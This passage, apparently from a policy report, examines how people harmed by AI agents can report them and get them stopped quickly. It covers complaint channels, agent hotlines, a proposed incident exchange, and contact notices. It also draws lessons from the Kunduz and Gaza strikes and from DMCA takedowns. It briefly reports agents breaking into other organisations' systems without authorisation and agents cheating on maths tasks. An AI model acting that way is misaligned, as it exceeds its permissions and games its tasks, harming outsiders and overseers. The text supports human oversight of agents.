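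A person who doesn't know which model an agent uses therefore has to guess, or fill in a form at every vendor. Developers told the researchers that to fix a problem they need to know the model, its version, how the customer reached it and the location. A harmed stranger probably knows at most the location. But they do know when the incident happened and the words the agent sent them, and a vendor would need both to search its logs. A form for affected third parties should ask for those first.

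Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts, including developers, security researchers and academics. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to had not known about the available channels, particularly those at OpenAI and Anthropic, so the general public probably finds the forms even harder to locate. Only three of the 12 systems, including Anthropic's, accept anonymous reports.

OpenAI also has a phone line, answered by an AI agent, that people can call without an account. According to OpenAI's *AI phone support*, the AI agent can't submit a report, connect the caller to a live agent or start an account review.

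The researchers behind the survey built a reporting system, also called FLARE-AI, so that people wouldn't have to fill in repeated forms. Anyone can describe a problem once, answering as few as six required questions, and choose several developers and incident databases to receive the report. This could help someone who can't tell which vendor to contact. When the system launched in July 2026, most deliveries did not yet work. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) wrote in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that only a few organisations had agreed to receive its reports. FLARE-AI cannot itself stop an agent, and the recipients decide what to do with a report.

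### Hotlines for agents and an exchange for companies

Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (2026) reported that two hotlines opened in September 2026 for AI agents to report suspected misbehaviour by other agents. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, runs the AI Contact Hotline and asks humans not to use it. An agent can send it a message by writing the text into the address of a web page it requests, a method chosen because many sealed-off test environments only allow agents to fetch pages.

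The second service, Agent Hotline, is for agents with full internet access, but people can use it too. It can also make reports public, according to Begeek's *Des hotlines pour que les IA puissent dénoncer d’autres IA* (2026). An outsider could therefore file a report to warn others, or in the hope that the operator reads it. Neither hotline controls the agents reported to it.

It is also unclear how many agents will report anything. Begeek describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked on mathematics problems and some began to cheat. About a quarter objected, and some used a bug-reporting tool to alert humans. In the Hugging Face break-in, only five or six agents considered raising the alarm, and none did.

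The proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE, relies on companies to report their own incidents. The Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 100 technology companies and other organisations, published a draft for comment in August 2026. Members would have to report any case in which an AI system got into someone else's systems without authorisation, whether or not anyone intended it. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* gives the timetable:

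- notify the affected organisations as soon as possible;
- send SAFE a confidential report within four business days;
- publish a preliminary account within 30 days, where appropriate;
- report on repairs within 90 days.

The first of these duties could help a victim that has noticed nothing, like the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into, but it would not give that victim a way to make a company stop. The draft invites independent researchers, infrastructure operators and others to take part, but it is unclear whether a private person could submit anything. SAFE would have no power to halt an agent either. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) says SAFE is meant for shared learning rather than blame or enforcement, and compares it to NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation.

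SAFE may not achieve much even as a learning exercise. OpenAI and Anthropic did not belong to the alliance when it published the draft, as Cybersecurity Dive pointed out. Their agents had caused the best-known break-ins, yet neither company would have had any obligation to SAFE. Members would also get no legal protection for what they disclose, which gives them a reason to describe their incidents cautiously.

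### A hotline run by attorneys general

A public body could put more pressure on a company. In the United States, state attorneys general enforce consumer protection law. *How an AI Hotline Could Help AGs Effectively Govern AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes that they set up an online portal for complaints about AI, ideally one for all 50 states. Frazier thinks AI needs its own portal because people would struggle to find the right place in a general one, and because the reports would reach the right officials sooner.

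The proposal is mainly a way to gather information. Frazier would invite good and neutral experiences as well as complaints, partly because the people who choose to write in may not be typical. The portal is meant for consumers to describe AI tools they use. Someone harmed by another person's agent could presumably write in too, but the form might not have a place for their case. An attorney general could later use the reports to issue guidance or sue a company. That might prevent later harm, but it is unlikely to stop an agent that is already causing harm.

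People can report only the harms they notice. State auditors reviewed how New York City enforces its law on automated hiring tools. The city's consumer agency had received only two complaints, but the auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the companies they examined, according to Hoodline (2026). A rejected applicant can't easily tell that software was involved, so the staff of a public complaint desk also need to look for problems themselves.

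### Reaching someone who can fix the problem

Even a complaint to the right company may reach somebody who can't do anything about it. New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection addressed this problem in October 2026, when it proposed rules for automated customer service. Businesses would have to tell customers when they are dealing with a machine and let them talk to a person instead, Sundaram (2026) reported in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*. The rules would cover traditional phone menus as well as AI chatbots, according to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service*.

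According to Chatbots Behaving Badly, a website by the commentator Markus Brinsa, a single step, such as pressing 0, would put the customer in a queue to speak to a person and give an estimated wait. If nobody was available, or the queue was unreasonably long, the business could offer one of seven alternatives, such as an email address or a callback within a stated time. If a business offered none of this, the city would presume that it was breaking the rules unless the business showed otherwise.

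Businesses would also have to log whether each customer reached a person, joined a queue or received an alternative. Brinsa objects that these logs would not show whether the person reached then corrected the charge or returned the call as promised. The proposal includes one indirect check, a count of interactions with customers who had already used the system in the previous 72 hours. A high count suggests that problems are going unsolved, but the count leaves out customers who gave up.

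California sets a firmer deadline. From 1 January 2027, businesses must try to put a customer through to a person within 15 minutes or call back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). That deadline, too, covers only making contact. Both sets of rules concern customers, so they would probably not help the clinic, which has bought nothing from the company whose agent keeps calling it.

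ICANN's contract with registrars comes closer to what a harmed person needs. Registrars must review certain reports of illegal activity within 24 hours, and the reviewer must have the power to act on them. However, this rule covers only reports from the police and similar authorities. Everyone else is entitled to "reasonable and prompt steps", with no fixed deadline.

Whoever answers complaints about an agent should be able to identify the agent and stop it without asking permission. A receptionist at the recruitment firm who promises to pass on the nurse's message can do neither. The nurse can find this out early by asking whether the person can stop the emails and, if not, who can.

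### A model contact notice

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, suggest that every agent should have at least one human being who can answer for its actions, and that those who deal with the agent, or a mediator, should be able to find out who that is. A contact notice is a simple way to arrange this. The recruitment firm could add one to every email its agent sends:

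> An AI agent, reference NR-07, sent this message for Northgate Recruitment. To object or make it stop, you can contact agent-complaints@northgate.example or +1 202 555 0177 without an account. A person reads these messages, and the agent cannot. We reply in English and Spanish from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m. Eastern time every day, and the agent sends nothing outside these hours. Someone who can stop the agent will reply within two hours. If nobody does, you can write to our email provider, Postway, at abuse@postway.example and quote NR-07. This notice expires on 1 June 2027.

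The reference identifies the agent and is the same in every email. A separate number for each message would help the firm find the right message, but it would also let the firm identify who had complained, even if the complaint came through a relay. The complaint channel should work in the languages the agent uses. An agent that can write in 40 languages can easily upset people who can't write a complaint in English.

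Running the agent only during the complaints desk's hours slows the firm's work somewhat, but nobody has to wait until morning while the emails keep coming. An operator whose agent works all night, as MJ Rathbun did, would need someone on call. The two hours start when the complaint arrives, and an automatic reply doesn't count as a response.

The fallback has to be someone who has power over the operator and has agreed to the role. Here the email provider can block the firm's messages, but it can't delete anything the agent has posted elsewhere. An operator whose agent publishes articles should name the company that hosts them as the fallback. The model vendor would be a good fallback for an agent that works in many places, and a regulator could be another where the law lets people complain to one.

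A phone call has less room for a notice, so the agent could give its reference and the complaints number at the start and repeat them before hanging up. On a platform, the notice could go on the agent's profile, with a link from each post. Some actions don't involve any message or page that could carry the notice. The agent that cancelled a stranger's gym reservation, for example, dealt only with the booking system. It would have needed to give the notice to the gym, and the gym to pass it on when telling the stranger about the cancellation.

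A dishonest operator could leave the notice out or print an innocent company's address on it. Northgate can make forgery easier to detect by keeping a copy of its notice in a fixed place on its own website, as with security.txt, so that anyone can compare the two. An operator with good reason to stay anonymous could give a relay's address, though a reader would then have to trust the relay. Vendors and platforms could refuse to serve agents that carry no notice. They would have to look for missing notices themselves, because people who receive a message without a notice have no address to complain to.

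The firm could test its notice by asking someone outside the company to object in Spanish on a Sunday evening and timing how long the emails take to stop.

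## Getting a warning to someone who can act in time

A complaint can go to the right address and still take too long to reach anyone who can stop the harm. Two air strikes show how this happens: a US strike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015 and an Israeli strike on an aid convoy in Gaza in 2024. Investigators and the aid organisations involved have reconstructed both in detail. The armed forces already had the hospital's location and the convoy's travel plan. On both nights, people also tried to pass on information that could have stopped the firing, but it had to go through so many people that it arrived late or not at all.

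### Kunduz, October 2015

MSF was running a trauma hospital in Kunduz when the Taliban seized most of the city at the end of September 2015. On 29 September, MSF emailed the hospital's coordinates, which it had shared before, to the US Department of Defense, the US army in Kabul and two Afghan ministries. According to MSF (2015), both American recipients confirmed receipt and said they had passed the coordinates to the appropriate parties. The US military's no-strike list included the hospital at its correct location.

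But the crew that attacked the hospital on 3 October did not have the list. General John Campbell (2015), the US commander in Afghanistan, explained why in *Statement on the Kunduz MSF Hospital Investigation*. The crew's AC-130, a gunship that circles its target while firing, took off 69 minutes early to help troops in combat, so the crew missed the usual briefing and left without the no-strike data. The troops turned out not to need help, and the aircraft went on to Kunduz, where Afghan special forces wanted air support for an operation against a building they believed insurgents held. On the way, the aircraft's electronics failed, and the crew could no longer send video or exchange emails.

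Near Kunduz, the crew believed that someone had fired a missile at them and moved about eight miles off, where their sensors were less accurate. When they entered the correct coordinates for the insurgents' building, the system pointed to an open field. They chose the nearest large building, which roughly matched the description they had but was the hospital. When the aircraft moved closer again, the same coordinates pointed to the correct building, but the crew kept relying on the description.

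A minute before firing, the crew sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters at Bagram Airfield and said they were about to attack. The headquarters had the no-strike list, but nobody there noticed that the coordinates matched an entry on it. Campbell said one contributing failure was the lack of a single system for checking targets against the list.

MSF began phoning for help eleven minutes after the gunship opened fire.

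| Time (a.m.) | MSF's log | US military's account |
|---|---|---|
| 2:07 | | The crew sends Bagram the hospital's coordinates |
| 2:08 | Staff put the first strikes between 2:00 and 2:08 | The gunship opens fire |
| 2:19 | Kabul office phones Resolute Support, the NATO-led mission in Afghanistan | An officer at Bagram takes a call from MSF at 2:20 |
| 2:20 | Kabul phones the Red Cross | |
| 2:32 | Kabul phones OCHA's military liaison; New York office phones the Department of Defense | |
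| 2:37–2:38 | | Commanders realise the mistake; the firing ends |
| 2:45 | OCHA replies that it has passed the message through "several channels" | |
| 2:47 | Kabul texts Resolute Support that one staff member is dead and many are missing | |
| 2:50 | Kabul tells the Afghan interior ministry, which promises to contact ground forces | |
| 2:52 | Resolute Support texts: "I'm sorry to hear that, I still do not know what happened" | |
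| 2:56 | Kabul again asks Resolute Support to stop the strikes | |
| 2:59 | Resolute Support texts: "I'll do my best, praying for you all" | |
| 3:09 | OCHA asks whether the firing has stopped | |
| 3:13 | Kabul replies that it has | |
| 3:14 | New York phones Washington about "ongoing" strikes | |

Campbell wrote that the headquarters and the special operations commander took until 2:37 to realise the mistake, 17 minutes after the call to Bagram. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which oversees American forces in the region, later explained part of the delay in its *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*. It wrote that it was unclear at first who was firing on the hospital, because there was fighting all around the city. The warning then had to pass through several levels of command to the US commander on the ground, who could talk to the gunship through an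 air controller but could not see the hospital. The headquarters could have worked out who was firing much sooner by comparing MSF's call with the coordinates the crew had sent 13 minutes earlier. CENTCOM called the steps that several people took in this period "inadequate", but neither account shows how long the warning was delayed at each stage.

The American accounts also differ on whether the calls helped. Campbell stated that the gunship had "already ceased firing" when the headquarters understood what was happening, in which case the calls changed nothing. According to CENTCOM, the relayed messages led the ground commander to realise what was happening and halt the strike at about 2:38. Both accounts summarise the same investigation, so one must be wrong on this point.

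MSF's review put the end of the attack much later, between about 3:00 and 3:13. The texts are consistent with this, since the Kabul office was still asking for the strikes to stop at 2:56 and its contact did not reply that they were over. But the people texting from Kabul were not at the hospital, and MSF's New York office phoned Washington about continuing strikes a minute after the Kabul office reported that they had ended. In 2016 MSF asked the US military to explain the difference and to say who was responsible for calling off a gunship that had lost much of its ability to communicate. By then the known death toll had risen from at least 30 to 42.

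If the American times are correct, the firing ended more than 20 minutes before MSF's contact promised to do their best. The people sheltering in the hospital needed to know whether it was safe to come out and treat the wounded, but none of the replies in the log included that information.

CENTCOM (2016) reports that the military then checked its coordinates for MSF and similar sites, and began loading the no-strike database onto aircraft before take-off. It gave MSF's leaders direct contact details for the US command centre. It also retrained more than 9,000 people and considered discipline for 16, some of whom lost their commands or received reprimands. Contacting the command centre directly skips several steps in relaying a warning, but the centre still has to reach the crew. New targeting procedures may cover that step, but they are classified.

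### Gaza, April 2024

World Central Kitchen, a charity that feeds people in wars and disasters, arranged to move a shipment of food from a jetty to its warehouse in Deir al-Balah on 1 April 2024. Mark Binskin, a former head of Australia's armed forces, later examined that day's attack on the charity for the Australian Government, which published his findings in the *Special Adviser Public Report on the Government of Israel's Response*. He could not compel anyone to answer his questions, but the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) let him watch 90 minutes of drone footage without sound.

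The charity sent its plan, including the route, the vehicles and photographs of the staff, to the Coordination and Liaison Administration (CLA), the Israeli office that handles daily coordination with aid groups. CLA translated the approved plan and sent it to Southern Command, the headquarters above the units in Gaza. Southern Command issued an order about the delivery but sent the convoy's movements in a separate annex several hours later. The details never reached the brigade in the area or its drone operators. Shortly after the attack, Garcia and Gore (2024), in *WCK calls for independent investigation into IDF strikes*, wrote that Israeli authorities had known the charity's route and mission. The officers who decided to fire did not know them, although the officials who had approved the plan did.

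That evening a drone filmed a guard on one of the aid trucks firing into the air. World Central Kitchen's policy was to use unarmed guards, and Binskin could not establish how armed ones had come to be there. A brigade officer thought that Hamas was hijacking the convoy. The brigade's attack cell, the team that directed its strikes, told CLA that it had seen armed men, and CLA tried to find out who they were:

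1. CLA tried to contact the convoy directly and failed.
2. It tried the charity's international contacts and eventually reached its headquarters in the United States.
3. The headquarters made several attempts to reach its staff in Gaza, and got through on WhatsApp to a colleague who had gone ahead to the warehouse.
4. The colleague replied that the guards had "fake guns".
5. The headquarters told CLA that it was in touch with its team and would deal with the guns once the delivery was done.

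Binskin could not establish exactly when each message was sent, but the exchange seems to have continued after the strikes, so CLA apparently did not know what was happening. The charity's headquarters also seems not to have known how urgent the question was, since it offered to deal with the guns later.

Someone with authority had intervened. When the brigade asked to strike the escort vehicles outside the warehouse, its superiors refused because aid trucks were too close. The division commander then prohibited further strikes around humanitarian convoys that night, and the brigade commander passed this on to his chief of staff. But once the escort vehicles left the warehouse, the brigade's staff decided that the situation had changed and they could attack. The guards had left in another direction in their own vehicle.

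A drone hit the charity's three vehicles one after another between 23:09 and 23:13. Survivors of the first strike moved to the second vehicle, and survivors of the second moved to the third. Binskin thought one person probably died in the first vehicle, two in the second and four in the third. No outside warning could realistically have got through in the two minutes between strikes, but the brigade itself could have stopped. IDF rules required it to identify the second and third vehicles afresh before firing on them, and it did not.

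The IDF said it had become aware of the mistake almost immediately, but personnel who spoke to Binskin indicated that they had learned of it from social media after about an hour.

The IDF later tightened its rules for approving strikes and created a joint cell where CLA, Southern Command and aid groups meet daily and weekly. These meetings may help the next plan reach the right units, but they can't resolve a question that comes up while a drone is following a car. Binskin recommended guaranteed real-time communication between aid groups and CLA, markings visible at night, and sharing aid workers' GPS positions with the military. He thought a working line between CLA and the convoy would probably have cleared up the confusion. CLA would still have had to get the answer to the brigade and persuade it to wait.

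### The Israeli legal review

Within days of the attack, the IDF dismissed two officers from their posts and reprimanded three more senior ones. It took more than two years to decide whether to open a criminal investigation. The IDF's *Criminal Investigation Decisions Regarding 5 Incidents* (2026), published on 19 August, acknowledged "serious failures" in how officers concluded that Hamas was in the vehicles, but found no reasonable suspicion of a crime, given the signs that had made the officers suspicious.

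The IDF also says its personnel spent about half an hour trying and failing to contact World Central Kitchen to check who was in the vehicles. Binskin had found that CLA did reach the charity, but not the people in the convoy. The IDF also mentions that the vehicles left the agreed route, but the head of its own inquiry had told Binskin that nobody noticed this until later and that it played no part in the attack.

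World Central Kitchen (2026) rejected the account, saying it confused different events and shifted the blame, and repeated its demand for an independent commission. Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom called the decision "shameful" in a joint statement (DFAT, *Israel closing the investigation into strikes on World Central Kitchen convoy*). Poland, one of whose citizens died, summoned Israel's ambassador. Polish prosecutors have conducted their own investigation, according to the Polish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *MFA statement* (2026).

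### Other notices that failed in Gaza

Human Rights Watch (2024) identified eight Israeli attacks between November 2023 and April 2024 on convoys or buildings whose coordinates aid organisations had given to the Israeli authorities. The attacks killed at least 15 people, and none of the organisations received a warning beforehand. One of the eight was the attack on World Central Kitchen, and the table covers the other seven. UNRWA is the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, and Anera is an American aid organisation.

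| Date | What Israeli forces hit | Israeli explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November 2023 | MSF convoy turning back from a checkpoint; two people died | Troops saw an uncoordinated convoy approaching and fired warning shots, which may have ricocheted |
| 9 December 2023 | UNRWA guest house | An error, as a senior officer told UNRWA |
| 8 January 2024 | MSF shelter; a five-year-old girl died | The military denied the strike to The New York Times, but MSF says officials later called it collateral damage |
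| 18 January 2024 | Guest house of two medical and relief charities | Six explanations, often contradictory, according to the charities |
| 5 February 2024 | UNRWA food truck at an agreed waiting point | Officials acknowledged the attack and promised to prevent another, according to UNRWA |
| 20 February 2024 | MSF guest house; two people died | At first, "terror activity" in the building; in 2026, that the troops lacked up-to-date information |
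| 8 March 2024 | Home of an Anera worker; at least three people died | The target was a Hamas member who had taken part in the attack of 7 October 2023 |

The two MSF cases that the IDF also reviewed in 2026 show the same gap between officials and troops in the field. The IDF found that the troops who shelled the guest house in February did not know it belonged to MSF and approached from behind, where they could not see the sign on the front. MSF told Human Rights Watch that Israeli officials confirmed after the attack that they had the coordinates. In November, final approval for the convoy had not reached the soldiers at the checkpoint, and the convoy turned back after waiting for hours. MSF says it kept CLA informed throughout, while the IDF says soldiers had asked the convoy to wait and had warned that its return could not be coordinated.

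The IDF decided not to open a criminal investigation in either case. MSF, which had submitted both cases for review, condemned the outcome in its *Statement on Israeli Military decision to deny criminal investigation* (2026).

UNRWA staff tried to warn the Israeli authorities while their convoy was in danger. They reported reaching the waiting point and later reported hearing naval gunfire nearby, but a shell still hit the last truck.

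Counting World Central Kitchen, the IDF accepts that in at least three of the eight attacks, troops lacked information that other Israeli officials had. The others are harder to classify. If the strike on the Anera worker's home deliberately targeted a militant, as the IDF says, the officers may have known about the notice and attacked anyway. In that case, a faster channel would not have changed their decision, just as it would not have protected the Syrian hospitals from an air force that meant to hit them.

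The eight cases also cannot show how often notice fails, because Human Rights Watch selected attacks in which it had failed and did not count the convoys that arrived safely. The official reviews don't show this either. PBS's *Israeli military launches criminal probes into killings of Hind Rajab* reported that by August 2026 the IDF had completed reviews of about 150 incidents but announced decisions on only five. One of the two criminal investigations it opened concerns an ambulance sent to rescue five-year-old Hind Rajab in January 2024. Israeli officials had coordinated the ambulance's journey, but a shell allegedly hit it when it arrived, killing both paramedics.

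### How delays add up

The time to effect is the sum of the delays at each link in the chain:

*T* = *d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ

If the harm continues at a steady rate *r*, the avoidable harm is *r* × *T*. Suppose a parcel company's agent misreads a customer list at 2 a.m. and starts sending 30 texts a minute to people who have never ordered anything. If the company took 17 minutes after the first complaint to stop it, as long as the US military took to recognise its mistake in Kunduz, the agent would send another 510 texts. If it took six days, roughly as long as MJ Rathbun's operator took to come forward, the agent would send another 259,200.

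Splitting *T* into its parts lets the company see where the time goes. The figures below are invented but plausible, both for a company that handles complaints about its agent through ordinary customer service and for one with a person on duty.

| Link | Customer service | Person on duty |
|---|---|---|
| Someone reads the complaint | 540 minutes, when the office opens | 2 minutes |
| They work out which agent is responsible | 40 minutes | 1 minute |
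| They reach someone who may stop it | 180 minutes | None needed |
| That person decides | 20 minutes | 3 minutes |
| The agent stops | 5 minutes | 1 minute |
| **Time to effect** | **785 minutes** | **7 minutes** |
| **Texts sent in that time** | **23,550** | **210** |

In the first case, having somebody read complaints at night would spare people about 16,000 texts, while halving the decision time would spare them 300. A company that measured only how fast its managers made decisions could work on speeding those up and overlook the delay before anyone reads a complaint.

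Every link also adds a chance that the complaint will get lost. If each of five links passes it on nine times in ten, independently of the others, the complaint gets through only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). With two such links, it gets through 81% of the time. Sending the complaint by two routes helps, because the faster one determines the time to effect. If two five-link routes have no link in common, at least one succeeds 83% of the time. MSF tried five organisations during the attack on its hospital, but every message still had to reach one of the few people who could contact the gunship.

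The formula leaves out the harm that occurs before anyone complains, which in Kunduz went on for eleven minutes. It also counts every minute after the complaint as avoidable, although even the best channel needs a few. Multiplying the harm rate by the minutes a faster channel saves gives a better measure of its value. In the parcel company's case, a person on duty saves 778 minutes and prevents 23,340 texts.

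The rate also isn't always steady. A post may do most of its damage on the first day, when most people read it. Some harms happen all at once, like the strikes on World Central Kitchen's vehicles or the gym cancellation. For a warning to help in those cases, *T* must be shorter than the time left to prevent or reverse the harm. The attack cell in Gaza had about half an hour, but the chain of contacts needed longer.

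### Shortening the chain

The parcel company can save the most time by sending complaints straight to a duty officer who is on shift whenever the agent is running and can stop it without anyone's approval. CLA was a contact point without that power. It had a good working relationship with World Central Kitchen, but it could only pass messages between the charity and the soldiers.

A reference number in each text would help the duty officer find the right agent, and so would a live record of what every agent is doing. The headquarters at Bagram had similar information, the coordinates sent by the gunship's crew, but nobody connected it with MSF's call. If the parcel company runs 20 agents and the complainant's text has no reference number, the duty officer can search the record for the complainant's phone number, if the complainant agrees to give it.

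Round-the-clock cover is expensive, and someone who runs a single agent from home can't provide it alone. They could authorize a relay or the model vendor to stop the agent at night. This adds no extra step if the relay can act by itself, but if it can only phone the sleeping operator, the delay remains. Shifts also matter because tired people make mistakes. The US soldiers in Kunduz had been fighting for nearly five days and nights, and Campbell counted fatigue among the causes.

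Whoever orders a stop should state exactly what it covers and who can lift it. The division commander's direction in Gaza referred to strikes "around humanitarian convoys", and the brigade's staff decided that it no longer applied once the vehicles had driven off. If the parcel company's duty officer tells a colleague to stop the agent from texting "that list", somebody may restart it with a supposedly corrected copy that has the same error. "Send no texts until I have checked the list" is much harder to misunderstand.

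Notices given in advance should be in the system that acts, as no-strike data now is on American aircraft. If an agent's software checks the clinic's registry just before dialling, nobody has to remember the entry or compare two lists in a hurry. The software should check the number it is about to dial, not the number in the agent's plan. In Kunduz, the crew had the correct coordinates for the building they meant to attack, so checking those against the no-strike list would have found nothing wrong. Only the coordinates of the building they were actually aiming at matched the hospital's.

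This check works even when nobody is awake, but someone who complains at 2 a.m. has usually given no notice, so the company needs the duty officer as well.

Finally, the complainant needs an answer they can use. A reply such as "I'll do my best" does not tell them whether to wait, try someone else or protect themselves. The duty officer could write: "I stopped the agent at 2:09. You may still get texts that were already on their way. If any arrive after 2:15, ring this number." The complainant can then report whether the texts have stopped, which they will know before the company does. OCHA's liaison asked MSF at 3:09 whether the firing had stopped, but by the American account it had ended half an hour earlier.

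The company should also record when the complaint reached each step in the chain. If the agent took 40 minutes to stop, the record will show whether the duty officer was asleep, could not find the agent or hesitated, and the company can fix the problem before the next complaint. More than a decade after the attack on its hospital, MSF has no public record of what caused the 17-minute delay.

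## Deciding on a complaint that may be false

A complaint may reach the duty officer within minutes and still be false, and the officer usually has to act before finding out. Suppose that Northgate Recruitment's agent also sends employers profiles of people it has found online, with a new batch every afternoon. At 10 a.m. a bookkeeper who has never dealt with Northgate complains that an employer turned her down because her profile mentioned a fraud conviction, which she says she doesn't have. If Northgate waits until it has searched the court records, more employers will read the same claim that afternoon. But if it stops the agent whenever it gets a complaint like hers, a rival agency can shut the agent down by emailing a false one.

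Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop* that the emergency button on an escalator carries the same two risks. In February 2026, an escalator near Boston trapped a man by his clothing. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the button, and he died ten days later. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its buttons because it feared pranksters, and put up prominent signs only after an escalator had strangled a rider. London instead fines people who activate an emergency system without good reason.

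With AI, stopping systems too rarely seems to be a bigger problem so far than stopping them too often. Perez used two language models to classify about 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database and found that nobody had stopped the system in roughly 80% of the 1,213 kept in the analysis. The database collects reports of harm, though, so it provides little evidence of how often people would stop agents needlessly if stopping them were easy.

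### When to pause before the facts are known

A provisional pause is a temporary stop imposed before anyone knows whether a complaint is true. Let *C* be the cost of a needless pause, *H* the harm that a justified pause prevents, and *p* the probability that the complaint is true. Pausing gains *H* if the complaint is true and loses *C* if it is false, so it pays on average when:

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

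Rearranging this gives the threshold:

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

Doctors use the same rule to decide whether to treat a patient before they are sure of the diagnosis. If an afternoon's pause costs Northgate $500 in lost business and would save the bookkeeper $20,000 in lost wages, the threshold is 500 / 20,500, or about 2.4%. Northgate should pause if the chance that her story is true is higher than that.

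*H* includes only the harm that a pause can still prevent. If every employer had already read the profile, *H* would be close to zero and Northgate would need to send corrections instead. When *H* is very large, it can make sense to act on very little proof. For example, the US TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which Perez also discusses, requires platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, even without a court order.

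A pause can also harm outsiders. If an agent arranges insulin deliveries and pausing it would do $60,000 of harm to patients, the threshold for a pause to prevent a $20,000 harm rises to 75%. Perez compares such cases to a chemical plant, where an abrupt shutdown can cause the leak it was meant to prevent.

The formula counts everyone's losses equally, but the operator pays for the pause while someone else suffers the harm. If Northgate expected the bookkeeper's case to cost it only $1,000 in legal fees and bad publicity, its own threshold would be 33%, and it would ignore many complaints that justify a pause.

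### Sorting a thousand complaints

Suppose an operator receives 1,000 complaints and 20 are true. That 2% share is just below the threshold, so pausing for every complaint would be a mistake. It would prevent $400,000 of harm but cost $490,000 in needless pauses.

A quick check changes this. A member of staff looks in the agent's records to see whether it did anything like what the complaint describes. If this check catches 90% of the true complaints and wrongly passes 5% of the false ones, the results are:

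| | True | False | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint passes, and the agent pauses | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| Complaint fails, and the agent carries on | 2 | 931 | 933 |

The 18 justified pauses prevent $360,000 of harm and the 49 needless ones cost $24,500, so the system is worthwhile even though nearly three-quarters of its pauses are needless. A complaint that passes the check has about a 27% chance of being true, far above the 2.4% threshold, while one that fails has about a 0.2% chance. Two of the complaints that fail are true, so people need a way to add evidence and ask again.

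An operator that used Northgate's private threshold of 33% would not pause for any of the 67.

Pausing would cost more than it saves if each justified pause prevented less than about $1,360 of harm, or if each needless one cost more than about $7,350. The harm from unwanted marketing emails would often be below $1,360. The calculation also assumes that most false complaints are easy to spot. If a rival learned to write complaints that always passed the check, 980 needless pauses would cost $490,000, more than the 18 justified ones save. Each pause may also cost more as pauses accumulate, since customers who tolerate one interruption might leave after ten.

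### Copyright takedowns

Online platforms have long had to act on complaints they can't verify. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law of 1998, protects them from liability for what their users upload if they follow a procedure:

1. The copyright holder sends a notice that identifies the work and the copy, gives contact details, and states a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised.
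2. The platform promptly removes the copy.
3. The uploader can send a counter-notice, which states under penalty of perjury that the removal was a mistake. It must include a name and address so that the copyright holder can sue.
4. The platform restores the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the copyright holder has gone to court.

The law therefore favours the complainant at first and leaves proof for later. Anyone who knowingly sends a false notice can be liable for damages, but such cases rarely succeed because it is hard to prove what the sender knew.

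Software now sends and processes most of these notices. Copyright holders reported more than 5 billion links to Google's search engine in 2025, or nearly 10,000 a minute, according to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”*. Link-Busters, a company working for book publishers, reported 3.2 billion of them. Google removed 54% of the links, took no action on about 3%, and blocked in advance another 35% that were not in its search index. In *Google's Frozen DMCA Report Misses 3.4 Billion URLs, Raw Data Shows*, Van der Sar counted another 5.25 billion links reported in 2026 up to 28 November.

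The 3% is not an error rate, since nobody could check so many links by hand. Some senders have reported Wikipedia entries, newspaper articles and government websites. Google usually catches mistakes about sites with an established audience and reputation, so it probably misses more mistakes about obscure sites.

YouTube publishes more about abuse. It treats a request as abusive if its reviewers think the sender is falsely claiming to own the work, and as invalid if the sender has misunderstood the process or left something out. Google's *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report* gives these shares for the second half of 2023:

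| Tool | Who can use it | Abusive | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public web form | Anyone | 6.17% | 6.48% |
| Copyright Match Tool | Approved users | 0.96% | 4.04% |
| Enterprise web form | Approved users | 0.00% | 1.34% |

An open form attracts more abuse, but YouTube still removed the video in 86% of the requests made through its form. The abusive share was again just over 6% in 2025, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. If complaints about agents were equally reliable, pausing an agent would be much easier to justify than in the example of 1,000 complaints. They might not be, because a competitor would gain more from stopping a whole agent than from removing one video.

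Content ID, YouTube's automatic system for finding copies, made 2.5 billion claims in 2025. Uploaders disputed only 0.51% of them, but won 67% of those disputes. The low dispute rate may mean that most claims are correct, or that many people don't think a dispute is worth the trouble. A claim lapses if the claimant doesn't respond within 30 days, so winning a dispute doesn't always mean that someone decided the uploader was right.

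The right to reply helps little if nobody considers the reply properly. *How an AI Content Mill Put a Real Musician Through Copyright Hell* (Gault, 2026) reports that YouTube removed Samantha Shokin's recording of a public-domain Bulgarian folk song after Media Nov Records, a company that advertised automated takedowns, claimed the recording. YouTube rejected both of her counter-notices, saying it was unclear whether she had a valid reason, and told her to contact the copyright holder. Media Nov didn't answer her emails, and she couldn't find a working phone number for the company.

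Media Nov later withdrew the claim, as IBTimes UK's *AI Music Company Running 500 YouTube Channels* (2026) reports, and did so within minutes of receiving a journalist's email, according to Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026). YouTube's figures suggest that Shokin's trouble was not unusual. For removals in the second half of 2023, YouTube refused to forward about three-quarters of counter-notices. Many of those were probably poor, for instance because the uploader thought crediting the owner was enough, but YouTube could also refuse a person who had a good case and worded the form badly.

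### The EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied to online platforms generally since February 2024, gives both sides more ways to object. Most of its rules would also suit AI agents, although it was written for content on platforms.

| Rule | What it provides |
|---|---|
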